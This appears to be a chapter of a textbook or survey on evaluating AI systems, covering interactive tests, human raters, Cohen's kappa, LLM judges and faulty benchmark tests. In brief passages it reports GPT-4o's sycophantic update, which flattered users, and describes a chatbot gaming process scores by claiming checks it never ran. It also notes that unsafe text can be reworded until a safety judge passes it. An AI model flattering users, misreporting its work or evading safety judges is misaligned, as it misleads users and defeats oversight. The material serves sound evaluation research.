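A scripted conversation fails the second condition. A tester might prepare five messages for the health chatbot and send them in order, whatever it replies. If the chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to the arm, the next message is still "I am 58 years old". Asking good questions therefore doesn't help the chatbot. The test would become interactive if a person, or a program with the facts of the case, answered the chatbot's questions.

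In a scripted test, the chatbot's earlier replies stay in the conversation and form part of what it reads next, so the test can check whether the chatbot contradicts itself. But nothing outside the chatbot responds to those replies, and Xuan and colleagues classify such a test as sequential and not interactive.

Tool calls are harder to classify because only some of them change the situation. A chatbot that uses a calculator to work out a dose has just done hidden computation before answering. If it books the last appointment at a clinic, it has changed what it and the clinic's patients can do next. Even a short task with one tool call can be interactive if the result changes the situation the system faces or how the evaluator will score it.

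Private reasoning alone does not count as interaction. A model may revise its diagnosis three times before it replies, but nobody has answered it and no test result has come back. The reasoning may still be useful evidence if the evaluator can read it.

By the same principle, several kinds of test that seem modern or realistic do not count as interactive. Replacing a benchmark's questions every month makes them harder for models to memorise, but each question may still be a single exchange. Running a program to check that finished code works does not make a coding test interactive either.

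The definition is less clear about tests that allow interaction but score only the result. Xuan and colleagues write that a test of an AI agent is not interactive if it judges only the final output. However, their survey of interactive evaluations includes many that check only whether the agent reached its goal. These positions are compatible if the final state of an environment, such as a correctly booked appointment, counts as evidence of the interaction in a way that a final answer does not. Evaluation D remains a doubtful case because its users and the chatbot respond to each other for an hour, but the researchers score only the users' decisions. It would clearly qualify as interactive if they also analysed the conversations, as Bean and colleagues did in their medical trial.

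### Recording the process without scoring it

Xuan and colleagues sort interactive evaluations along two axes, which correspond to the evidence and the procedure in their mapping E: X → Y. The first is what the system interacts with, which may be tools and environments, users, other agents, or a changing mixture of these. The second is how the evaluator judges the trajectory. The evaluator may check whether the system completed the task, how well and efficiently it worked, whether it recovered from problems, or whether it behaved safely and cooperatively.

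In a selection of influential benchmarks placed on these axes, most concentrated on task completion and few tested recovery. Many recorded the whole trajectory but scored it only as a success or failure. Tests that combine users, tools and lasting memory were the rarest, although they come closest to how companies deploy such systems. Because the selection didn't include every benchmark, it supports a claim about the general pattern but not about exact proportions.

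An evaluator could test recovery in the health chatbot by having a user say early on that she takes no medicines, then, after the chatbot recommends aspirin, mention that she takes blood thinners. The final advice shows whether the chatbot corrected itself. The trajectory also shows whether it told her that the earlier advice was dangerous, which matters if she has already taken the aspirin.

The main argument for scoring only success is that success is clear, whereas people disagree about what makes a good process. Xuan and colleagues reply that scoring only success also involves a judgment about process, because it treats every successful route as equally good. Their reply is persuasive when routes differ in danger or cost. When routes don't, a final score is simpler and cheaper, and they accept that it may be the better choice.

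Developers can also game process scores. A chatbot could learn to write "let me double-check that" without checking anything. To guard against this, Xuan and colleagues recommend scoring observable behaviour instead of how careful the system sounds. For example, a tester can plant an error and see whether the system repairs it, or count unnecessary tool calls. They also recommend reporting success, process and risk separately, so that a high completion rate cannot hide dangerous steps.

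### An interactive diagnosis without a patient

A test can be interactive without a real patient, as in a study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses illness by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), and the study appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the benchmark, SDBench. It uses 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each begins with a few sentences about the patient. The system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which it may do only once. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. The Gatekeeper refuses vague requests, so the system has to order a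 particular blood test rather than "blood work".

The published cases do not include results for every test someone might order. At first the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" for missing results, but this hinted that the request was not relevant to the diagnosis. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent realistic results that fitted the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its responses, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

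SDBench meets all three of Xuan and colleagues' conditions. The Gatekeeper is outside the diagnostic system, and the findings it reveals depend on what the system asks. The system's questions and test orders affect the judgment because a missed question can lead to a wrong diagnosis and every test adds to an estimated cost. On their second axis, the benchmark scores task completion and efficiency. Its place on the first axis is debatable because the Gatekeeper takes the patient's role but answers in clinical language and supplies laboratory results, which makes it more like a searchable case file than a user.

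In the 2025 experiments, scoring cost as well as accuracy showed a large difference between two systems with similar accuracy. OpenAI's model o3 with a short prompt diagnosed 78.6% of cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,850. One version of MAI-DxO, which used the same model to play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argued for cheaper tests, diagnosed 79.9% correctly at an average of about $2,400. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. MAI-DxO asked about this before ordering tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. With the short prompt, o3 ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong.

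The newer results are higher. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. The emergency cases matter because the 2025 version used only cases chosen for their difficulty, none with a healthy patient, so it could not measure false alarms. The physicians worked alone, whereas in a hospital a generalist could refer a difficult case to a specialist.

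These results are strong for a system that has to decide what to find out, but they do not show how well MAI-DxO would question a patient. Unlike the Gatekeeper, a patient may forget when the pain began, leave out an embarrassing detail or misunderstand a medical term. Incomplete information from users was one of the main problems in Bean and colleagues' trial. In HALIE's terms, SDBench measures the quality of both output and process, but only from a third-party perspective, because there is no patient to report whether the questions were clear or the conversation frightening.

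Microsoft plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but has given no start date. EconoTimes reports that patients will interact with MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. That would test whether the system can get the information it needs from patients. Agreement with physicians would not show that the patients received better treatment or recovered sooner.

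## People as judges: users, experts and hired raters

In Microsoft's planned study of MAI-DxO, patients will take part but won't judge anything. Physicians, who won't use the system, will supply the standard for evaluating it. Classification schemes often merge these roles. Ma and colleagues, for example, ask who is "participating" in an evaluation, and include both people who use a system and those who only mark its output.

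### Taking part and judging

People take part in an evaluation if their behaviour is some of its evidence. They judge if they decide how good something is. The five evaluations of the health chatbot divide these roles differently, and a satisfaction survey combines them:

| Evaluation | Who takes part | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| A (exam questions) | Nobody | A script with an answer key |
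| B (written questions) | Nobody | An LLM judge |
| C (written questions) | Nobody | Ten doctors |
| D (decisions of users) | 200 users and a control group | Researchers who know the correct decision |
| E (records after release) | Patients | Staff who know the later diagnosis |
| Satisfaction survey | Users | The same users |

People who write an answer key are also judges. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, three doctors set the correct courses of action, so their opinion affected the scores of all 1,298 participants. A study can therefore have many participants but few judges.

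### Four kinds of judge

Intended users are the people a system was built for. Domain experts have training in the subject it covers. Other affected people live with its consequences, whether or not they use it. Hired raters judge outputs for pay, usually through an online platform. These labels describe different things about a person, so one person can fit several.

The 12 journalists who tested AngleKindling, a tool that suggests story angles, were both intended users and experts. Ma and colleagues also describe a study in which teachers, who were experts but not the intended users, judged an AI tutor built for students. The teachers could tell whether an explanation was correct, but had to guess whether a student would find it confusing or dull. Ma and colleagues suggest that parents and school administrators could also act as judges, but warn that such groups may have different priorities.

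The word "expert" also needs checking, because its meaning varies. On crowdworking platforms, it can mean a worker who has passed a qualifying test. In the original paper on the voting site Chatbot Arena, the experts were graduate students. At OpenAI, "expert testers" are staff who know how the company wants its models to behave.

### Users and onlookers

Researchers often pay people to rate transcripts because this is cheaper than recruiting users. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of judge. Online workers held 314 conversations with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 and rated each one afterwards. For 96 of these, three other workers read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they were the user. The correlation between the user's preference rating and the readers' average was only 0.14 for conversations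 about an emotional experience and 0.35 for those about a factual topic.

In one conversation about taxes, the user began formally while the chatbot wrote "Ah" and "huh", and the user gradually became more casual. The readers rated the pair's similarity of style 4.33 out of 5, but the user rated it 2. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user noticed the early mismatch and felt a need to adjust, while the readers may have focused on the later part of the conversation.

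Some of the gap is probably noise, because the three readers also agreed poorly with one another, and an average of three inconsistent ratings can't correlate strongly with any other measure. A larger group of readers might have come closer to the users' ratings.

Third-party raters are more consistent about some qualities than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings by 117 hired raters of 200 conversations in which one party recommended films. About five raters scored each conversation on 18 qualities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reliability of their average rating was 0.69 for accuracy and for satisfaction, but 0.47 for rapport and 0.41 for humanness. Ratings of satisfaction, trust and willingness to use the system also tended to rise and fall together. The raters seem to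 have formed one general impression and applied it to every question, which psychologists call a halo effect.

The recommender in these conversations was a person, not a chatbot. The study also has no ratings from the original film-seekers, so it can show where onlookers agree with one another but not whether they judged the film-seekers' feelings correctly.

### Experts and lay people

Lay people can miss things that experts notice. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It replied once with no assigned role, once as a friend and once as a therapist. Two clinically trained raters and 94 lay raters looked for specific behaviours in the replies, such as endorsement, which includes agreeing with the poster about what caused a problem or who behaved badly.

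A majority of the lay raters spotted 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, and 86% of the instances of soothing. The lay raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), although LLM judges found more endorsement in the friend's.

With 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The experts often disagreed with each other about endorsement, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. Chi and colleagues did not measure harm, and they accept that endorsement can be appropriate when someone has been treated unfairly. The lay raters were reading strangers' posts, so the study doesn't show what the people who wrote them would have noticed. The person a writer blames for a quarrel also has a stake in a reply that takes the writer's side, but never sees it.

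Experts and lay readers reached opposite verdicts on literary writing in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025). Three AI models and writers from leading US creative-writing programmes imitated 50 well-known authors. Then 28 of these trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of excerpts without knowing who had written them. When judging writing quality, the trained writers chose the AI text in roughly 27% of comparisons and the general readers in roughly 57% (calculated from the reported odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82).

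The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, trained writers preferred the AI text in 58% of comparisons and general readers in 70%. The first result still shows that the choice of judge can reverse a result, but it is not evidence that experts will always reject AI writing.

Chi and colleagues' experts could point to a specific sentence that the lay raters had missed. The trained writers had weaker grounds for saying they were right, because general readers may have noticed the AI's clichés and not minded them. A literary magazine would have reason to follow the trained writers, while a publisher of popular fiction might prefer the general readers' judgments.

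In April 2025, OpenAI had to choose between the judgements of users and experts before it released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days because the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The users were a good source on whether they liked the replies, but liking them didn't mean the replies were good for them. But the experts' warning was vague. They had not identified flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

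### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Evaluations with several judges often report inter-rater agreement, which is how far different judges give the same verdict on the same items. Suppose two doctors mark 100 of the health chatbot's replies as good or bad:

| | Second doctor: good | Second doctor: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: good | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| First doctor: bad | 10 | 10 | 20 |
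| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 replies, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But each doctor calls 80% of the replies good, and two people who did that at random would often agree by luck. They would both say "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both say "bad" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining possible agreement the doctors achieved:

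κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The doctors' kappa is low because most of their agreement concerns replies that almost anyone would accept. Each doctor called 20 replies bad, but the other agreed on only half of them, and these are the replies that matter if the evaluation is meant to find dangerous advice.

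Raw agreement can even rise while agreement beyond chance disappears. Suppose both doctors call the same 90 of 100 replies good, and each calls a different five of the remaining ten bad. Raw agreement is now 0.90, but chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05.

A similar pattern occurs in real data. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a majority of annotators rated 82.1% of 421 user messages as natural, but kappa was only 0.057. One annotator rated 11.9% of the messages as natural and another rated all of them that way. *MEDAL* (2025) reports raw agreement above 95% on whether a chatbot's replies were unsafe, but two raters who each marked 2.5% of replies as unsafe at random would also agree about 95% of the time.

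Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the mix of items. If the two doctors marked a different set of replies, each called half of them bad, and they again agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. A low kappa on a lopsided set therefore does not prove that the raters were careless, and kappas from different sets are hard to compare. For two raters and two possible verdicts, it is best to publish the whole table so that readers can calculate both agreement and kappa.

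### When disagreement is informative

Neither figure shows why judges disagreed. A doctor may have misread the question or clicked the wrong button. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, separate such errors from "human label variation", which is legitimate disagreement that reflects differences among people. They cite an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two datasets of human preferences for training language models. Judges disagreed about more than 30% of the items, and pure error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements.

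In an example from *GrowLoop* (2026), a user is very excited about having just moved into a new apartment, and the chatbot replies with practical concerns. One rater thought this dampened the mood, while another found it considerate because it might prevent a decision the user would regret. Clearer instructions could make the raters agree only by telling them which view to take.

Judges can also disagree because the items are hard to tell apart. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose the better of two AI-written research reports. Two experts who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The reports may have been about equally good, or the experts may have valued different things in research.

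Researchers can partly separate these causes by asking raters for their reasons or showing them the same item twice. A rater who reverses a verdict and can't say why has probably made a mistake. In interviews for *MEDAL*, several annotators attributed their few disagreements to personal opinion. Differences in strictness also cause disagreement, but statistical adjustment can remove much of their effect. Müller and colleagues found that the reliability of a single rating was zero for 17 of their 18 qualities when they treated differences in strictness as noise, but between 0.12 and 0.30 for all 18 when they allowed for each rater's strictness.

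Averaging hides these disagreements. Suppose ten people rate two versions of the health chatbot. The first gets 3 out of 5 from everyone, while the second, which is very blunt, gets 5 from half of them and 1 from the other half. Both average 3, but only the second gives the developer a reason to let users choose the tone. An average can also hide the views of a small group. If each of Chakrabarty and colleagues' 544 readers had cast one vote, and each group had split as it did in the study, the prompted AI text would have won about 56% of the votes. The trained writers clearly rejected that text, but the total would not have shown this because they were only 5% of the readers.

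Some disagreement between raters is not worth keeping. If nine doctors call a child's dose dangerous and the tenth disagrees because he misread the child's weight, the tenth opinion is a mistake to correct. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that error is hard to tell from real variation in practice. They also accept that some decisions need a single answer, and suggest courts as a model, because judges issue one binding ruling but record their dissents. An evaluation can do the same by publishing each person's rating along with the average. HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings for training models, at first contained only averages, and the individual ratings were added later.

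### Open voting sites

Open voting sites are hard to place among these kinds of judge. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one such site, where a visitor types any question and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one, calls a tie or declares both bad, and the votes determine a public ranking. The site later became LMArena and is now called Arena.

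Voters judge conversations they took part in, so their votes are first-person judgments. They are users because they asked the question, but nobody knows whether they needed the answer or were just testing the models. They were not hired, and their expertise is unknown. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. In *The Trust Paradox* (2026), all eight computer scientists interviewed preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, but four wanted the sites to disclose who the voters were.

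To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked their graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers and to look up the facts. Voters agreed with a student 73% to 83% of the time, and two students agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, and every group chose the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, in about 76% to 89% of comparisons. Two judges who each chose it at random 80% of the time would agree on 68% of comparisons, as in the worked example. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and students to factual errors that voters overlooked. The students may have caught these errors as much because they were told to check facts as because of any greater expertise.

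The site has since tried to infer expertise. LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes using a language model to label about 5.5% of questions as "expert" from their wording alone. The ranking based on those questions differs substantially from the main one, and GPT-4o does much worse in it. The label applies to the question rather than the person asking it, although LMArena has described these as questions from expert users. One labelled question asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and its use in game theory, which could easily come from a student who can't tell whether the answer is right.

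Scale, an AI data company, knows more about the voters on its own site, because Scale Labs took their most recent job titles from their résumés. Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report in *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* that profession strongly affected which models people preferred. But voters are still lay people when they ask about something outside their profession, as when a lawyer asks about a rash.

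Voters may also respond to presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 French-language votes on Compar:IA, a site run by the French government. Answers with more bold text and more varied vocabulary won more often, even after allowing for which model wrote them. Adjusting for presentation, including length, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. But the adjusted ranking was not clearly a better measure of ability, and good formatting can make an answer more useful. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings.

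Small leads on such sites are unreliable. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing three in every 100,000 votes can change the top of a ranking.

Voters' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. Of these votes, 17.1% were "both are bad", and the share for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose even among votes from the same network address, so new and harsher voters can't fully explain the rise. But when voters chose a winner in 2024, they favoured the stronger model as often as before. A developer who wants to know whether this year's health chatbot is more acceptable than last year's should therefore have the same people judge both versions now, instead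 of comparing new ratings with old ones.

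## Automated judges and simulated users

A team that changes its health chatbot every day cannot ask ten doctors to grade every version, so it uses software for most of the judging. This software may be a language model or a program that follows fixed rules. A language model can also play the patient in a test, replacing a participant rather than a judge.

### Static and generative evaluators

Ma and colleagues divide automated judges into two kinds. A static evaluator compares a system's behaviour with an established correct behaviour, like the script in evaluation A that checks answers against a key. A generative evaluator is a language model that judges outputs, usually those of another language model, as in evaluation B.

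Bordes and colleagues have a longer list of automated judges:

| Type of judge | How it reaches a verdict | Example with the health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reference-based | Compares the output with a reference answer | Count the exam answers that match the key |
| Reference-free | Calculates a property of the output without a reference | Measure how varied the replies are |
| Execution-based | Runs the output and checks the result | Let the chatbot book an appointment in a test calendar, then look for it there |
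| Specialised model | A model trained for evaluation returns a score | Score each reply with a model trained on patients' preferences |
| General LLM | A general-purpose language model follows instructions to judge | Ask an LLM judge whether each reply is acceptable |

They add a hybrid type, in which software might filter the outputs and pass the doubtful ones to people.

Other lists mix the kind of judge with the kind of evidence. Anthropic sorts the scorers in one suite of safety benchmarks into rule-based, judge-based (a language model grades free-form outputs) and trajectory-based (the scorer grades the transcript of a multi-turn conversation). The third category describes what the scorer reads, so it can overlap with the second when a language model grades the transcript.

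### BERTScore, perplexity and reward models

Some common metrics use a language model without prompting it for a judgment. BERTScore measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. A model called BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects how the sentence uses the word. The metric then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities, so "high blood pressure" can score well against "hypertension". Ma and colleagues do not count BERTScore as generative, because BERT supplies embeddings rather than generating text. That is reasonable, but it means a static evaluator can still be affected by a trained model's mistakes.

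Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives the *N* words of the text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Ma and colleagues list perplexity as static, which by their definition requires a known correct behaviour, while Bordes and colleagues list it as reference-free. Each classification fits one use of perplexity. When researchers test how well the chatbot's own model predicts letters written by doctors, the letters are the reference. If they instead use a second model to calculate the perplexity of the chatbot's replies, there is no reference, and the result mainly shows how predictable the wording is.

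A reward model fits neither of Ma and colleagues' categories. It is usually a language model trained on people's choices between replies and altered to return a number instead of text. It isn't static, because it needs no reference answer, and by the reasoning about BERTScore it isn't generative, because it writes nothing. Bordes and colleagues place it under specialised models. In practice it belongs with LLM judges, because its score is a learned estimate of what people would prefer and needs the same checks.

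LLM judges can also be given references to grade against. A good answer key makes it much easier for an LLM judge to determine whether advice is right. *Safety Direction Adapter*, a 2026 paper on making modified models safer, used LLM judges to mark exam answers and included the correct answer in their instructions. The UK's AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, has experts write the grading guidance for long scientific tasks so that software can score the answers quickly and cheaply.

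### How an LLM judge works

To set up evaluation B, the developer first writes a rubric with the criteria for the judge to apply. If the rubric is only "Is this reply good?", the judge has to use its own definition of good. A better rubric might be "Does the reply recommend emergency care when the symptoms call for it?", with a description of what counts as a pass. The judge then receives the rubric, the patient's question and the chatbot's reply.

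Next, the developer chooses the form of the verdict. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, each judge returned a label (aligned or misaligned) and a rating from 1 to 9. The judge could not see human labels, other judges' verdicts or its own earlier ones. *UDHRBench* also tried three prompts: brief instructions, detailed instructions, and instructions with four examples.

The wording of a judge's prompt can greatly affect how closely its ratings match people's. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rate summaries on four criteria and compared its ratings with people's. The average correlation was 0.40 when the model gave only a score, 0.45 when it explained the score afterwards, and 0.52 when it analysed the summary first. Adding one example to the analyse-first prompt reduced the correlation to 0.37. GPT-3.5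 is long out of date, and a current judge may respond differently to each change, which is a reason to test the prompt instead of copying one that worked for another model.

The alternative to rating one reply at a time is a pairwise choice, in which the judge sees two replies and picks the better one. Because the judge may favour whichever reply comes first, evaluators often run each comparison twice with the order swapped. Suppose chatbots X and Y answer the same 100 questions:

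| Verdict | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X wins in both orders | 40 |
| Y wins in both orders | 30 |
| Whichever reply comes first wins | 25 |
| Whichever reply comes second wins | 5 |

X would win 40 + 25 = 65 comparisons if its reply always came first, but only 40 + 5 = 45 if it always came second. A developer who used only one order could therefore report either chatbot as the winner. Counting the 30 inconsistent pairs as ties gives X 40 wins, Y 30 wins and 30 ties, which shows both X's lead and how often the judge's choice changed with the order.

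The last step is to combine the verdicts. Pairwise choices may be combined into a win rate or an Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses as in chess. Bordes and colleagues use MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge, to illustrate both swapping and Elo ratings. Developers usually average single ratings, but *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns against this when the numbers stand for verbal labels. The step from "poor" to "fair" may be larger than the step from "good" to "excellent", so it is safer to report how many replies received each rating.

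Others need the details of all these steps to repeat the evaluation. Bordes and colleagues ask researchers to document which model they used as a judge, how they prompted it, its temperature (a setting that controls how much its answers vary), and how well it agreed with other judges or people.

### Biases and what reduces them

Besides position, the style and source of a reply can affect an LLM judge's verdict. A judge may favour text from certain models, including the one it runs on. Bordes and colleagues give the example of a GPT-4 judge that favours replies written in GPT-4's style. If the health chatbot runs on the same model as its judge, the judge may also get the same medical facts wrong and miss the chatbot's mistakes.

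Self-preference is easier to detect when the judges come from several developers. In *UDHRBench*, the judges came from the same four model families that wrote the replies, and each judged the other families' replies as well as its own. If one judge is much more favourable to its own family's replies than the other three are, self-preference is a likely reason. But a safety filter stopped one judge, Fanar, from judging some of the replies, leaving 2,178 of the 3,356. Those were probably not a random sample, because a filter is most likely to block the most sensitive material. A fair comparison between judges would use only the replies that all four judged.

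LLM judges can also confuse one criterion with another. Hu and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's scores on one criterion sometimes correlated better with people's scores on a different one. Its scores on the four criteria also correlated with each other more than people's did, much like the halo effect that Müller and colleagues found among hired raters. To test for this confusion, Hu and colleagues devised 18 ways to damage one quality of a text while leaving the others mostly intact. For example, putting a summary's sentences in the wrong order should lower its score for coherence but not for grammar. Even GPT-4 confused criteria in these tests. A developer can test a current judge the same way by changing only the dose in replies that doctors have approved and checking whether the score for medical accuracy falls.

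Rewording a response can change an automated judge's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that safety judges gave inconsistent verdicts on translations and paraphrases of the same response. Someone could exploit this by rephrasing unsafe text until a judge passes it. The inconsistency also makes comparisons between languages unreliable, since a chatbot might seem less safe in Hindi than in English only because the judge is less consistent in Hindi.

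A panel of judges can reduce the effect of one judge's quirks, but a majority vote may hide how little the panel agrees. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used three models as judges and based all its main results on their majority verdicts. The three were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, and pairs of judges agreed on roughly 36% to 53%. Three judges choosing between two labels by coin toss would be unanimous 25% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the paper covers fifteen benchmarks with different rubrics, but it suggests that many of the majority verdicts carried little information. Two of the judges were small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so a stronger panel might have agreed more.

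Models with similar training can make the same mistakes, so LLM judges can agree closely with each other and still be wrong. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a study of 42 LLM judges, argues that consensus among language models is not alignment with people. Checking whether a judge agrees with people requires people's verdicts on the same items.

### How often researchers check the judge

Yang and colleagues examined how often researchers make this comparison. From 14,171 papers at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected 3,334 in which a system wrote open-ended text. Fewer than 1% of these papers used an LLM judge before 2023, but 46% did in 2025. The share using human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025.

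In 2025, 46% of papers used an LLM judge, but only 16% explicitly compared one with human evaluation, or roughly a third of those that used a judge. Over the whole period, 679 of the 3,334 papers used an LLM judge, and 254 made the comparison. That is 37.4% of the papers with a judge and under 8% of all papers.

Of the 433 papers with both an LLM judge and human evaluation, 179 did not compare the two. About three quarters of those 179 used both to assess at least one of the same criteria, so some of the missing comparisons would have taken almost no extra work.

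Yang and colleagues found that, after allowing for year, task and conference, papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely to include human evaluation as papers without one, so the figures do not show that LLM judges are simply replacing people. Researchers who evaluate more thoroughly may use both. The counts depend on language models that read the papers. These models agreed with human readers about the use of LLM judges in 95% of a sample of 110.

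In studies that compared LLM judges with people, agreement depended on the criterion. Yang and colleagues had people extract the results from 70 papers. The median correlation between LLM judges and people was moderately high for overall quality, but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, and the judges also agreed poorly with people on how useful a text was for its task. The results varied widely between papers. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that picks the better chatbot overall will also correctly identify whether a chatbot's problem is unclear wording or unhelpful advice.

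### Validating a judge when people disagree

A low correlation isn't always the judge's fault. If human ratings contain a lot of random error, even a perfect judge cannot match them closely. The highest correlation to expect between two sets of ratings is

√(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

In the film-recommendation study by Müller and colleagues, the average rating of humanness had a reliability of 0.41. A perfectly consistent judge that captured everything the raters had in common would reach a correlation with that average of only about √0.41 = 0.64. For accuracy, which had a reliability of 0.69, the ceiling would be 0.83. Researchers should report how well people agree with one another alongside any figure for the judge, because a correlation of 0.6 would be close to the ceiling for humanness but well below it for accuracy.

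Another approach is to improve the human verdicts before using them as a standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can judge proposals for AI safety research, a task with no answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, revised their scores and stated how confident they were. Estimated agreement with other researchers was 53% before the discussion and 68% for the verdicts that researchers felt strongly about afterwards. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because a researcher had misread the proposal.

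Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. They estimated human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%. The best model, Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal in 60% of them, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test can barely distinguish even Fable 5 from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents at the time, so there is no sign yet that better general ability brings better judgment on this test.

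The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because only the researchers could discuss the proposals and change their minds. One reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes per proposal, and suspected that neither they nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models may have given too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

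*LigBench* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a similar task. Several AI researchers with PhD-level training compared 100 randomly chosen pairs of research ideas, and an LLM judge showed substantial agreement with them on overall rating, contribution and soundness. The two studies differ in subject, material and how the pairs were chosen, and it is not clear which difference matters most. A developer who wants to use an LLM judge for research ideas would have to validate it on the kind of ideas it will judge.

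Keeping only clear cases, as Baig and colleagues did, tests more fairly whether a judge can recognise a clear difference, but it gives no evidence about cases on which people legitimately disagree. If six of ten doctors accept a blunt reply and four don't, a judge that accepts it matches the majority, but its verdict doesn't show the disagreement. The developer can instead ask the judge for a probability, or run it many times, and compare the result with the 60% of doctors who accepted the reply.

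### When static checks are wrong

A static evaluator avoids many of these problems because it applies the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects, shows how much this can matter. Each problem describes a fault in real software. A model changes the code, and the benchmark then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model, one to check that the fault is gone and the other to check that everything else still works. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped select the problems, and three reviewed each one.

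Even so, many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the problems:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | What happens |
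|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow | 35.5% | The tests require one particular way of writing the solution |
| Tests too wide | 18.8% | The tests check for features that the description does not mention |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | Various |

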